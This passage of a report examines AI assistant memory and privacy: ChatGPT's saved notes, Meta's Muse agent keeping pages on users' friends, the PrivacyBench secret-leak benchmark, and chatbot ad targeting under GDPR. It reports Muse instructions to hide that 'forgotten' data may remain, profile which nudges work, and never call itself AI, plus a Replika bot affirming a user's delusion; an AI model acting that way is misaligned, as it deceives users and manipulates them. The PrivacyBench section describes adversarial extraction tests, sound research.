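Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each note using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of the notes and special-category data, such as information about health or religion, in 7%. Of the participants, 54% had at least one special-category note, and 35% had one about their health.

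These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise. About 144 of the 2,050 notes (7 per cent) were about sensitive matters, but only 84 notes of any kind followed a detected request. Even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive notes without being asked.

However, GPT-4o's labels were not always reliable. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English notes themselves, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time on average. Special-category data is uncommon, so if GPT-4o had wrongly flagged just 3% of the harmless notes, those mistakes would account for about two-fifths of the notes it put in that category. It may also have missed some sensitive notes, and the agreement rate doesn't show which error was more common.

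One note in Italian recorded that the user had rheumatoid arthritis. Garimella found notes recording psychiatric drugs and their doses, a fertility treatment, and a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. Fortune (2024) had reported that OpenAI designed the feature to refuse to save passwords, but two of Garimella's 12,112 notes contained working login details, including a username and password from a student's database homework. About 65% of the notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone liked to work.

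The 28% figure greatly understates how much of this data the law covers. Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A note in someone's account relates to the account holder, whom OpenAI can usually identify, so even "User prefers concise answers" is personal data. In their instructions to GPT-4o, however, Dash and colleagues gave a language preference as an example of non-personal information. The 28% is therefore better read as the share of notes whose wording contains identifying or similarly personal details. Legally, close to 100% of the notes are personal data, so people's rights to see, correct and delete their data cover the routine ones too.

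By October 2026, OpenAI had removed the promise about sensitive information from its help page. It warned instead that such information can appear in memory if users share it, and suggested a temporary chat for conversations they don't want ChatGPT to remember. The new text describes the software more accurately, but it leaves users to keep sensitive information out of memory themselves.

ChatGPT also stores information about people its users mention. Garimella found identifying information about someone else in 703 notes, belonging to more than a quarter of the users. The notes included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of ex-partners. These people are unlikely to know that the notes exist, so they can't ask for them to be deleted. Meta's Muse agent goes further and keeps files on its users' friends and family.

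### Goals, fears and moods

Dash and colleagues also found that 52% of the notes contained psychological information. They used seven categories from research on how people understand other minds: emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. One note recorded a fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions". Another recorded that the user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family.

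GPT-4o's labels were more reliable here, matching the researchers' own 93% of the time. But the categories are so broad that the notes may be less intimate than the 52% figure suggests. A desire could be any preference or goal, so a wish for shorter answers might count. One of the study's examples of psychological content is a user's remark that their hair looked like a basket of bananas, which counted as non-literal language. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological notes. The 27% without one make up about 14% of all notes.

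These notes emphasise desires, unlike the personality scores that researchers derived from Facebook Likes. A score shows roughly where Nadia stands compared with other people, while a note might record that she wants to leave her job by the summer and is afraid to tell her manager. Dash and colleagues relate this difference to a distinction in psychology between broad traits and "characteristic adaptations", such as a person's goals and plans. An assistant needs to know someone's goals to help with them over several months. Those goals would also interest advertisers, and Meta already uses conversations with its AI to choose advertisements.

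### Are the notes accurate?

The study's summary states that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users had said. That figure is the average share of a note's words that also appeared in a body of text from the same user, not the share of notes that were correct. The average was 47% when the researchers used only the message that triggered the note, 63% when they added the earlier messages in the conversation, and 70% when they added earlier notes from that conversation. It reached 84% only when they also included notes from the user's past conversations.

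More text contains more words, so some of that increase would occur even if the added text were unrelated to the note. ChatGPT had also written the earlier notes, so if it had wrongly noted that Nadia was a nurse, that mistake would make a later note about her nursing career look better grounded.

In a second test, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the same material. It classed 77% of the notes as restatements or paraphrases of that material, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The table gives examples that GPT-4o rated using only the message that triggered the note.

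| What the user wrote | What ChatGPT noted | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| That they had changed the Senate's powers in a political model | That the user had made this change | Directly stated |
| A request for questions to ask at the end of a job interview | That the user was preparing for an interview | Paraphrased |
| A question about a remark by the philosopher Schopenhauer | That the user was exploring his idea of the subject | Inferred |
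| A request to give someone, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting job | The new job, in sustainable fashion | Weakly supported |
| A request for a cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name | Unsupported |

The last note may well have been correct, because the name was probably in the file, which GPT-4o couldn't see. Other notes went beyond what users had said. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that they liked Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but they could have been making a playlist for a friend.

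Neither test checked whether what users said was true. Nadia might tell ChatGPT that she is a doctor to get a more technical answer about her treatment. A note recording this as fact would pass both tests and still be false. People manage how they come across to software too, so a faithful record of what they said will include whatever they exaggerated or made up.

### Rewording questions before sending them

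Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that would check a user's question before it reaches ChatGPT. A smaller language model predicts what note ChatGPT might save, warns the user about any sensitive information in it, and suggests a less personal wording for the question. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

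The researchers tried three openly available models. They either trained each one on about 87 examples from five users or gave it ten examples in its instructions. They rated 78% of the trained version's predicted notes as very similar to ChatGPT's real ones, compared with 84% for the version given examples in its instructions.

They then tested the rewording on about 36 questions. GPT-4o rated the new wording as revealing less about the user in 94% of cases for the trained version and in all cases for the other. The researchers' own judgments were similar. They also found that the answers were still as useful in 87% of cases for the trained version and 91% for the other.

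This was a small and fairly easy test, since a question without "I" will usually seem less personal than one with it. It also didn't show whether ChatGPT would stop saving notes. The Schopenhauer example suggests it might not, because ChatGPT noted the user's interest even though their question was impersonal. "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" could similarly lead to a note that the user is interested in quitting.

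Rewording may offer even less protection now that ChatGPT can draw on whole conversations. Dash and colleagues used their models to estimate what the notes would contain if ChatGPT saved one for every message. The share that GPT-4o labelled as containing personal details would rise only from 28% to between 32% and 35%, but there would be about eleven times as many notes. A temporary chat is simpler for a single private question, since it doesn't create memories and the user can include all the relevant details. Its main weakness is that people must remember to use it before they start.

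### What users want from memory

Rewording also removes the details that make memory useful. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) gives an example from Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, OpenAI's head of personalisation. Before a trip, a nurse had suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of laboratory results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. The recommendation relied on the kind of data that OpenAI had said it would try not to save unprompted. Wadsworth Kaplan has an obvious interest in promoting the feature, but her example shows why banning ChatGPT from remembering health information would make it less useful.

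Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, most of them students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. Many valued not having to repeat themselves, for instance when they returned to a large assignment. Others wanted answers that suited their field or habits. One person said an assistant with a memory would be "like someone who knows you" and would give "a sense of closeness". Some of these were hopes rather than experiences, since several participants had never used the feature or weren't sure it existed.

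They also had very different ideas of how memory works. Some believed ChatGPT forgot everything when they started a new chat, a belief that may lead people to confide things they would not want to see again. Others thought ChatGPT learned about them by adding their conversations to its training data, and worried that other people might see the information.

ChatGPT's memory adds notes about the user to the conversation as text, which leaves the model itself unchanged. However, OpenAI may separately use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to train its models, unless the user turns this off.

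### How a profile can change its subject

A profile can influence how people see themselves even if they never read it. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argued in *An Audience of One* that a targeted advertisement acts as a social label. When people believe an advertiser chose them because of what they did online, they take the advertisement as a judgment about what kind of person they are.

In one experiment, students planned a trip online and then saw an offer for a sophisticated restaurant. Some believed the advertiser had chosen them because of the websites they had just visited. These students were more interested in the offer, and saw themselves as more sophisticated, than students who thought the advertiser had targeted their age and gender or nobody in particular. In another experiment, people saw an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product. Those who thought it was based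 on their browsing came to see themselves as greener and became more willing to donate to an environmental charity.

The effect occurred only when the label fitted something people had already done. Advertisements for prams would probably not persuade Nadia that she wants children if she has never thought about it, but they might influence her if she had been looking at baby clothes. The experiments measured people's views soon after they saw the advertisement, so they don't show how long the change lasts. A ChatGPT note is a more explicit label, and the user may find it more convincing because it comes from their own words. This is speculation, however, since the experiments used advertisements.

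More direct evidence on conversation comes from *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which people described their own personalities before and after talking to a chatbot that used GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal or non-personal topics. They also had the chatbot complete a personality questionnaire to compare its answers with the participants' own.

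Li and colleagues found that after personal conversations with a chatbot, people's descriptions of themselves had moved closer to the chatbot's answers, and so closer to one another's. The shift was larger in longer conversations, and people whose views shifted more tended to enjoy the conversation more. But only the topic was assigned at random, so people may have talked for longer because they were enjoying themselves.

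The experiment also used only one chatbot personality, which makes the cause harder to identify. If GPT-4o described itself as kind and organised, people might come to see themselves that way for another reason, such as feeling better about themselves after talking about their own lives. Assigning people to chatbots with opposite personalities would be a better test. Friends also grow more alike in how they see themselves, and Li and colleagues cite research that found this even after a single conversation between two people. ChatGPT differs in scale, because hundreds of millions of people talk to a few models, whereas different friends pull people in different directions.

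*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) argues on philosophical grounds that chatbots can help write people's self-narratives, the stories they tell about who they are. People rarely work these stories out alone. Osler's sister, for example, would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister but would question the idea that she is a quiet one. Similarly, if someone describes an awkward conversation at work and a chatbot replies that they were brave, it offers an interpretation they might not have thought of.

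Osler sees benefits in this. People may find it easier to tell a chatbot something embarrassing, and a lonely person may feel that it recognises them as an individual. Stored records can also help someone with recurring depression, who might look at a mood diary and see that earlier episodes passed within weeks.

But the influence can go wrong in two opposite ways. In the first, people give the chatbot too much authority. They may take its interpretation of their lives as impartial, although its training data contains plenty of prejudice about whose behaviour is normal. Osler calls this "narrative deference", the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term for letting another party decide how to tell an important part of one's story. Memory could strengthen that authority, since people may trust an interpretation more when it draws on months of their own conversations.

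In the second, people have too much control. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so someone can have a flattering story about themselves confirmed again and again. Osler's most extreme example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion on the chatbot app Replika had reassured him of his abilities. He was later diagnosed with psychosis. We can't infer from one case involving a seriously ill man how often chatbots distort ordinary users' views of themselves, but it does illustrate the value of having someone, such as a sister, who questions the stories we tell about ourselves.

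Osler also points out that a detailed record can make it harder to move on. Someone who has documented years of depression may struggle to think of themselves as happy. An assistant that keeps giving career advice suited to a person who fears failure could have a similar effect. ChatGPT's newer memory can use the date to work out that a trip to Singapore is over, but it can't use the date to work out that someone no longer fears failure. Unless later conversations reveal the change, the user has to correct the record, which requires knowing what is in it.

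## What Meta's Muse agent records about its users' friends and family

ChatGPT's notes sometimes mention the people its users talk about, but Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, is instructed to keep a page on every person in its user's life and to update these pages hourly. Muse is an AI agent, so besides answering questions it can carry out tasks such as booking travel, filling in forms or negotiating a lower bill. To do so it needs access to the user's accounts, which are full of things other people wrote.

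### What Muse can reach, and where the data sits

People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and choose which other services it may use (Meta, *Introducing Muse*). These can include Google Workspace and bank accounts, according to a review quoted in Heer's *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’* (2026). Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Most of its functions are free. By early November, Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026).

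Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud that also stores the user's data. A separate program called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet, then allows it, blocks it or prompts the user to decide. Meta promises that no other user's agent can reach the machine, and that the company doesn't share conversations or the machine's data with its advertising systems. Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's AI models, and can tell Muse to "forget" specific things.

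Users still have to trust Meta not to look inside their machines. Meta's policies forbid this, but SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a Meta vice president, told WIRED it was technically possible. Later in 2026, Meta plans to offer a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. That version wasn't yet available when TIME reported on Muse in early October.

### A page for every person

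Most of what outsiders know about Muse's records comes from its internal instructions on how the model should behave, which users can find in Muse's file browser. Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted the instructions and shared them with WIRED. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports on a separate analysis, and a Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings.

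Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which summarises WIRED's findings, lists six of the headings on these pages. The pages cover relatives, partners, friends, colleagues and people the user only follows. In the example below, Clara, one of the friends at Nadia's table in Seville, has connected her email to Muse. The entries are invented, but they contain the kinds of detail the instructions specify.

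| Heading | What Muse might write about Nadia |
|---|---|
| Facts | Works in the same town as Clara; doesn't drink |
| History | Holiday in Seville; quarrelled over the hotel bill, since resolved |
| The relationship | Close; they confide in each other, but Clara thinks Nadia cancels too often |
| In common | Gardening, long train journeys |
| Open Threads | Waiting for test results; may leave her job |
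| Strengthening | Ask about the results on Thursday |

Muse's instructions require it to rely only on evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page. The instructions also cover groups, and according to TIME, Muse records disputes and "tensions and alliances" within a user's social circle.

Muse also profiles its user. Its instructions tell it to infer the user's goals, including those the user has "not said out loud", and to work out which prompts get a response. One example is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Muse can send Clara different messages and see which ones she acts on, without needing to guess her personality first.

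That may be what Clara wants if she has asked for help getting to bed earlier. But Meta also wants people to keep using Muse. Its instructions are to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by picking up inside jokes and memorable phrases, and never to call itself "AI" when speaking aloud. Knowing which nudges work would serve both purposes, and Clara would struggle to tell which one a given message served.

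Some of what Muse learns leaves the machine. According to the instructions, Muse agents "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive, after removing users' names and other identifying information. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product and does not share them directly between machines. This is consistent with Meta's promise that other agents can't get in, but someone told that a machine is "isolated" might assume that nothing gets out either.

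A lesson about the timing of messages reveals little about anyone, but one about supporting someone whose friend has a rare illness could reveal more, even with some identifying details removed. Removing such details didn't protect all the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. The risk depends on what the lessons contain and how well Muse cleans them. The instructions can't show either of these, or how accurate the pages are, because they contain only what Meta has told Muse to write.

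### Meta's answers

Meta told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to its users, "including information about others that you choose to share". The word "choose" overstates how much Clara decided. She connected her inbox, perhaps to have Muse cancel a subscription, but did not go through years of email deciding which of her friends' messages to share.

The company also said that users stay in control because they can tell Muse to forget things. TIME found that this doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information. ChatGPT has a similar limitation, but Muse's instructions also tell it not to mention that the original message may remain, and not to "frame that as something Muse failed to erase". Users who believe the information is gone have no reason to look for the message. If the information came from an email, Muse might also find it again the next time it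 reads the inbox.

To Meta's credit, users can open and export the files that Muse writes. Clara can check what it has recorded about Nadia if she knows the files exist, but TIME doubts that most users know about them.

### People who never signed up

Nadia doesn't use Muse, so she has no file browser, settings or "forget" command. Krištopaitytė (2026) writes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that "there's no way to opt out". Nadia could ask Clara to disconnect her email from Muse, but she would first have to know that Clara uses it, and she would have to ask everyone else she writes to as well.

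Suppose she spent an evening writing Clara an email about her own treatment. She made two jokes about the hospital food and left out how frightened she was, because she didn't want Clara to worry. In Goffman's terms, the email was a performance, with Clara as its only audience. Muse may reduce it to "having treatment, in good spirits", which would be wrong about her mood.

Muse can also record things about Nadia that she never wrote herself. After a cancelled dinner, Clara might complain to her sister that Nadia only thinks of herself. Recording that would not break the rule against inventing details, because Clara did write it. But people write unfair things when they're annoyed, and Clara will probably have forgotten the remark by the weekend. Nadia can't correct the record because she can't see it.

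If several of Nadia's friends use Muse, each friend's machine may hold a different page about her, based on the side of herself she shows that friend. Her audiences stay separate as long as the machines do. In this respect Muse is better for her than Facebook, where everyone could read her aunt's comment under her holiday photograph.

Some of this data is sensitive even when the agent uses it to be helpful. Meta's own example is that Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner party invitations. An allergy is health data, and a kosher or halal diet suggests a religion. Fortune (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described how his agent plans recipes to suit his daughter's love of baking. A parent can reasonably choose to share such details about a child, but nobody has the same authority over an adult friend.

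### Does a good friend do the same?

Muse's defenders could reply that good friends remember birthdays, allergies and quarrels too. Clara would be a worse friend if she forgot about the treatment, and few people would object to her writing the date of the test results in a notebook. If Muse reminds Clara to call on Thursday, Nadia may be glad to hear from her.

This is a good reason for Clara to remember, but it does less to justify how Muse does it. When two friends talk, each learns what the other remembers and can correct it. People also gradually forget old quarrels, which is part of how they make up, but Muse's instructions list resolved conflicts among the things to record.

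A diary is a closer comparison, because it is a lasting written record and the people in it don't know what it says. But Clara decides what goes into her diary, and she would never bother to write an entry on every colleague and every person she follows, which Muse does with no effort from her. A flaw in Meta's systems could also expose the secrets of millions of users and their friends, rather than those of one diary's owner. Encrypting the pages with a key that only Clara holds would make them much more like a locked diary, but it wouldn't change how much Muse collects.

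People have also let apps copy their address books for many years, but this precedent only partly supports Meta. In 2013, Facebook disclosed that a bug had exposed the phone numbers or email addresses of about six million users. Facebook had matched contact details from uploaded address books to people's accounts. Some users who downloaded their own data also received contact details that people they knew had never given to Facebook themselves.

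WhatsApp, which Meta owns, copied the phone numbers in its users' address books, including those of people who didn't use WhatsApp. It said it stored non-users' numbers only in a scrambled form that no longer counted as personal data. European regulators disagreed, and in 2021 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined WhatsApp €225 million, partly for failing to tell non-users what it did with their data. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court. People often hand over their friends' data, as WhatsApp's users did, but regulators have still held the company responsible for what it does with that data. Someone could learn far less about Nadia from a scrambled phone number than from a page on her friendship with Clara.

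### What the law requires and what regulators have done

The GDPR and its British equivalent exempt records that private individuals keep for purely personal purposes, so they don't restrict Clara's diary. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means of keeping such records. Only Nadia could give explicit consent to storing her health data, so Clara's agreement with Meta isn't enough. Without Nadia's consent, Meta would need to rely on another exception.

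People also have a right to see the data an organisation holds on them, but Nadia would struggle to use that right. Meta would have to search millions of machines it has promised not to look into, for pages that may call her only "Nadia from work". Data Protection Report (2026), discussing the British regulator's early thoughts on AI agents, notes that complex data flows can make it hard to identify or amend a particular person's data. Once users hold the encryption keys, Meta couldn't search the machines at all, so the strongest protection for Clara would make Nadia's rights harder to use. Even if Meta found the page, showing it to Nadia would reveal what Clara thinks of her.

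Meta could avoid much of this conflict by telling Muse to leave health, religion and quarrels out of its pages on other people unless the user asks for them, though Clara would then lose a few reminders.

Regulators have become more active since the October reports. That month Richard Nevinson, a British data protection official, warned developers of AI agents that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On 24 November, the day Muse reached the UK, the consumer regulator, the CMA, announced that Meta had made its terms fairer after talks and that the CMA would keep reviewing how Muse works in practice (CMA, 2026).

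The data protection regulator told Meta before the launch that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The statement doesn't explain how Nadia, as a member of the wider public, can control how Muse uses her data. The CMA advises people to check their settings, but people who don't have any can't follow this advice.

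Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation of Muse by several states. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) says the investigation follows reports that Muse profiled users and showed some of them other people's bank balances. Meta has 30 days to respond to a formal demand for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

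### How often assistants give secrets away

An assistant can also expose a secret without any technical fault, by including it in a message to the wrong person. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The assistants built for the study, like Muse, draw on a user's private documents and communicate with other people on the user's behalf, but the study did not test Muse itself.

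The researchers wanted to test whether software can keep people's secrets without publishing real ones, so they had a language model invent four communities with 48 users in total. The users had jobs, interests and relationships that changed over time. The model then wrote 31,972 documents for them, including messages, emails, blog posts, purchase records and chats with AI assistants. Most of the material was mundane, but the model also planted secrets, each with a list of the people allowed to know it. One was a 1980s-themed surprise party for a user's partner, Alex.

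When someone wrote to an assistant, software searched the user's documents for passages on similar subjects. A language model then used what the search found to write a reply in the user's style. Another model played an acquaintance who had up to ten rounds of conversation to learn the secret. It either asked directly ("I heard you're planning a party for Alex") or raised the subject indirectly, such as by chatting about 1980s music and then mentioning Alex.

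A leak counted only if the assistant fully revealed the secret to someone who wasn't supposed to know it. Three other models decided by majority vote whether this had happened, and human checkers agreed with their verdicts 93% of the time. The researchers tested five models as assistants, first with ordinary instructions and then with an added instruction to protect the user's secrets. The table shows how often each model leaked the secret when the acquaintance asked directly.

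| Model | Ordinary instructions | With privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6% | 10.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 18.1% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the instruction reduced the average leak rate from 15.80% to 5.12% across direct and indirect conversations. But their averages for direct questions don't match the models' individual results. A simple average of all the individual results, direct and indirect, gives about 16.2% without the instruction and 6.1% with it. The instruction clearly helped on either calculation, but with it Kimi K2 leaked more often when asked directly and less often when asked indirectly. A company therefore can't assume that telling a model to be discreet will work until it has tested that model.

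The instruction also made most of the assistants more helpful to people who were allowed to know. On average, they wrongly withheld secrets from these people in 28% of conversations, down from 36%. But in indirect conversations, GPT-5 Nano withheld more from everyone, and wrongly withheld secrets 38% of the time, up from 24%.

These rates don't measure how often an assistant would leak in everyday use, because every conversation involved someone trying to extract a secret. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that innocent conversations are risky too, since indirect approaches worked almost as often as direct ones (15.28% against 16.31%), but the indirect questioner was also steering towards the secret, which an innocent friend wouldn't do. However, the study didn't count hints or partial disclosures, and "I can't discuss the 28th" might be enough for Alex. More capable models have also come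 out since the test.

Unlike these assistants, Muse asks the user before it sends an email, so Clara could catch a sentence about Nadia's treatment in a draft to Nadia's manager if she reads it. Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex, so Muse asks only about more sensitive actions.

The privacy instruction left the search step almost unchanged. In about 62% of exchanges with someone who wasn't supposed to know a secret, the software still retrieved a document containing it, so keeping it out of the reply depended entirely on the model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend filtering documents by who may know their contents before the model sees them. That would be easy in the benchmark, where every secret comes with a list of people who may know it, but Nadia's email has no such list. Clara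 knows she can discuss the treatment with Nadia's aunt but not with Nadia's manager, and none of the six reported headings on Muse's pages is for recording that.

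## Meta's use of AI conversations for advertising, and what counts as consent

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, to choose the posts, videos and advertisements they see. By contrast, it promises to keep conversations with its Muse agent away from its advertising systems.

### What Meta changed

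Meta (2025) announced the change on 1 October and said it would notify users from 7 October, by email and in its apps. In its example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might start seeing hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots, just as if they had liked a page on the subject.

Few people mind others knowing that they like hiking, but people also ask chatbots about things they deliberately leave out of their profiles. Nadia, for example, might ask about the side effects of her treatment.

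Users can keep their conversations out of the system only by not using Meta AI, according to MacRumors' *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025), though they can limit advertisements on certain topics or block individual advertisers. Meta doesn't use conversations from before 16 December, and what someone says to Meta AI in WhatsApp doesn't affect their other accounts unless they have linked them. At launch, the change didn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

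Meta also says it doesn't show people advertisements based on conversations about topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. That promise covers only advertisements. The announcement doesn't rule out using Nadia's questions to Meta AI about her illness to show her videos about it.

Meta may still collect information about Nadia even if she avoids Meta AI. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Instagram's new privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user, including messages the user has shared. If Clara pastes one of Nadia's messages into Meta AI and asks how to reply, Meta can collect the message as information about Nadia.

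The policy also stopped explaining what information determines which advertisements people see. Naidu (2025) found, in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, that Facebook's policy lost the same explanation, along with its account of what shapes the feed and the links for managing the feed. Meta was therefore telling users less about how it chose advertisements just as it began to draw on a more intimate source, their conversations with AI.

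### A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 October 2025, 36 organisations asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to make Meta suspend the plan. Their *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), published by EPIC, a campaign group that signed it, makes two legal arguments.

One argument relies on the FTC's 2020 order against Facebook, part of a settlement that included a $5 billion penalty. The order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of any new or modified practice that uses consumer data, and forbids the company from misrepresenting the extent to which it keeps information confidential. Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but did not say until two years later that it would use conversations with them for advertising.

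The other relies on the general American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Meta can reply that nobody has to talk to Meta AI. The deception claim also has a weakness, because Meta gave ten weeks' notice and excluded earlier conversations. That claim is strongest for people who never noticed the email or didn't understand that "your interactions with AIs" meant the questions they had been asking.

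The change took effect on schedule, and the FTC doesn't appear to have replied publicly. Meta has since argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the 2020 settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If the court agrees, the FTC will probably find it harder to impose the tighter order the 36 groups want. Meta also reached a settlement with state attorneys general in 2026, but the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) criticises that settlement for leaving the company's advertising business unchanged.

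### How ChatGPT handles the same choice

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. They appear below answers for people on the free plan or Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements don't influence the answers and that advertisers never see anyone's conversations.

Unlike Meta, OpenAI lets people refuse some uses of their conversations for advertising. Its personalised advertising can use past chats, memories and a person's reactions to earlier advertisements. People can turn this off, but OpenAI still uses the current chat to choose advertisements. People on the free plan can remove advertisements altogether if they accept fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. Temporary chats don't show advertisements.

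OpenAI also keeps advertisements out of conversations about health or politics. This rule covers where advertisements appear, but the help page doesn't state a similar rule about which memories may influence the choice of advertisement. ChatGPT may have noted Nadia's treatment months ago. If she now asks about travel insurance, the conversation isn't about health, so the rule wouldn't prevent her from seeing an advertisement chosen using that note.

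Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, examined ChatGPT's advertising system by buying two advertisements that warned users the chatbot wasn't private. Cox reports in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (2026) that advertisers can describe the conversations in which they want to appear. They can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to its users. A list needs at least 25,000 entries to target the people on it, but a shorter one can be used to exclude people. OpenAI told Cox that it deletes the files after processing, usually within 24 hours.

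OpenAI can therefore keep its promise not to give advertisers anyone's email address even if a shop that already has a person's address uses it to reach them in ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reported that, under its US privacy policy of April 2026, OpenAI also receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners.

In Europe, OpenAI's privacy policy makes personalised advertising depend on consent, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes the choice as a prompt that users will see before personalised advertising starts. Generic advertising doesn't depend on consent, and uses the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced advertising in 31 countries from late August,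 without personalisation at first.

| Service | Advertising based on the current chat | Advertising based on past chats |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, in most countries | Yes | Yes, with no opt-out |
| ChatGPT, in the United States | Yes, except on ad-free plans | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| ChatGPT, in the 31 European countries | Yes, except on ad-free plans | Only if the user agrees |

These terms may change. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026, when it began to allow some health and finance advertisements. Someone who was comfortable with the rules in March may never have looked at the later changes.

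OpenAI has also taken a broad view of consent, arguing in an American court that a woman who sued it over her privacy had agreed, by accepting its terms and privacy policy, that it might disclose her prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). European law requires much more than this for consent.

### The European test for consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, add that a company needs separate consent for each purpose and that people can withdraw it at any time.

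Meta left the EU out of its change, but the change still illustrates what each part of the test requires. Consent is freely given if people can refuse without suffering for it, but Meta's users can refuse only by giving up Meta AI. Consent is specific if people can agree to one purpose and not another, but Meta bundles recommended posts with advertisements. Consent is informed if people know who will use their data and for what. Meta's notice might meet that requirement, at least for people who read it.

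Consent is unambiguous if people do something to show they agree, such as pressing a button. Silence doesn't count, and neither does a box the company ticked in advance. Someone who ignored Meta's email and kept chatting would not have consented under this definition. For health data and other special categories, consent must also be explicit.

The GDPR doesn't always require companies to get consent before using people's data. Other grounds include needing the data to fulfil a contract and having a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Meta tried both grounds before it asked Europeans for consent.

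### Pay or consent

From 2018, Meta claimed that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users. Ireland's Data Protection Commission rejected this in January 2023 and fined the company €390 million. Meta then claimed a legitimate interest instead.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on both arguments on 4 July 2023. The case began in Germany, where the competition authority decided in 2019 that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making users accept the collection of data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites (Pistilli and Trevelin). The Court held that a company can rely on a contract only where the service objectively can't work without the data, and doubted that this was true of personalised content. It also held that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent.

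Consent was the remaining option. The Court held that a company's dominance makes it harder to show that users agreed freely, though it did not rule out valid consent. Users must be able to refuse uses of their data that aren't necessary for the service and still keep using it. The company must therefore offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

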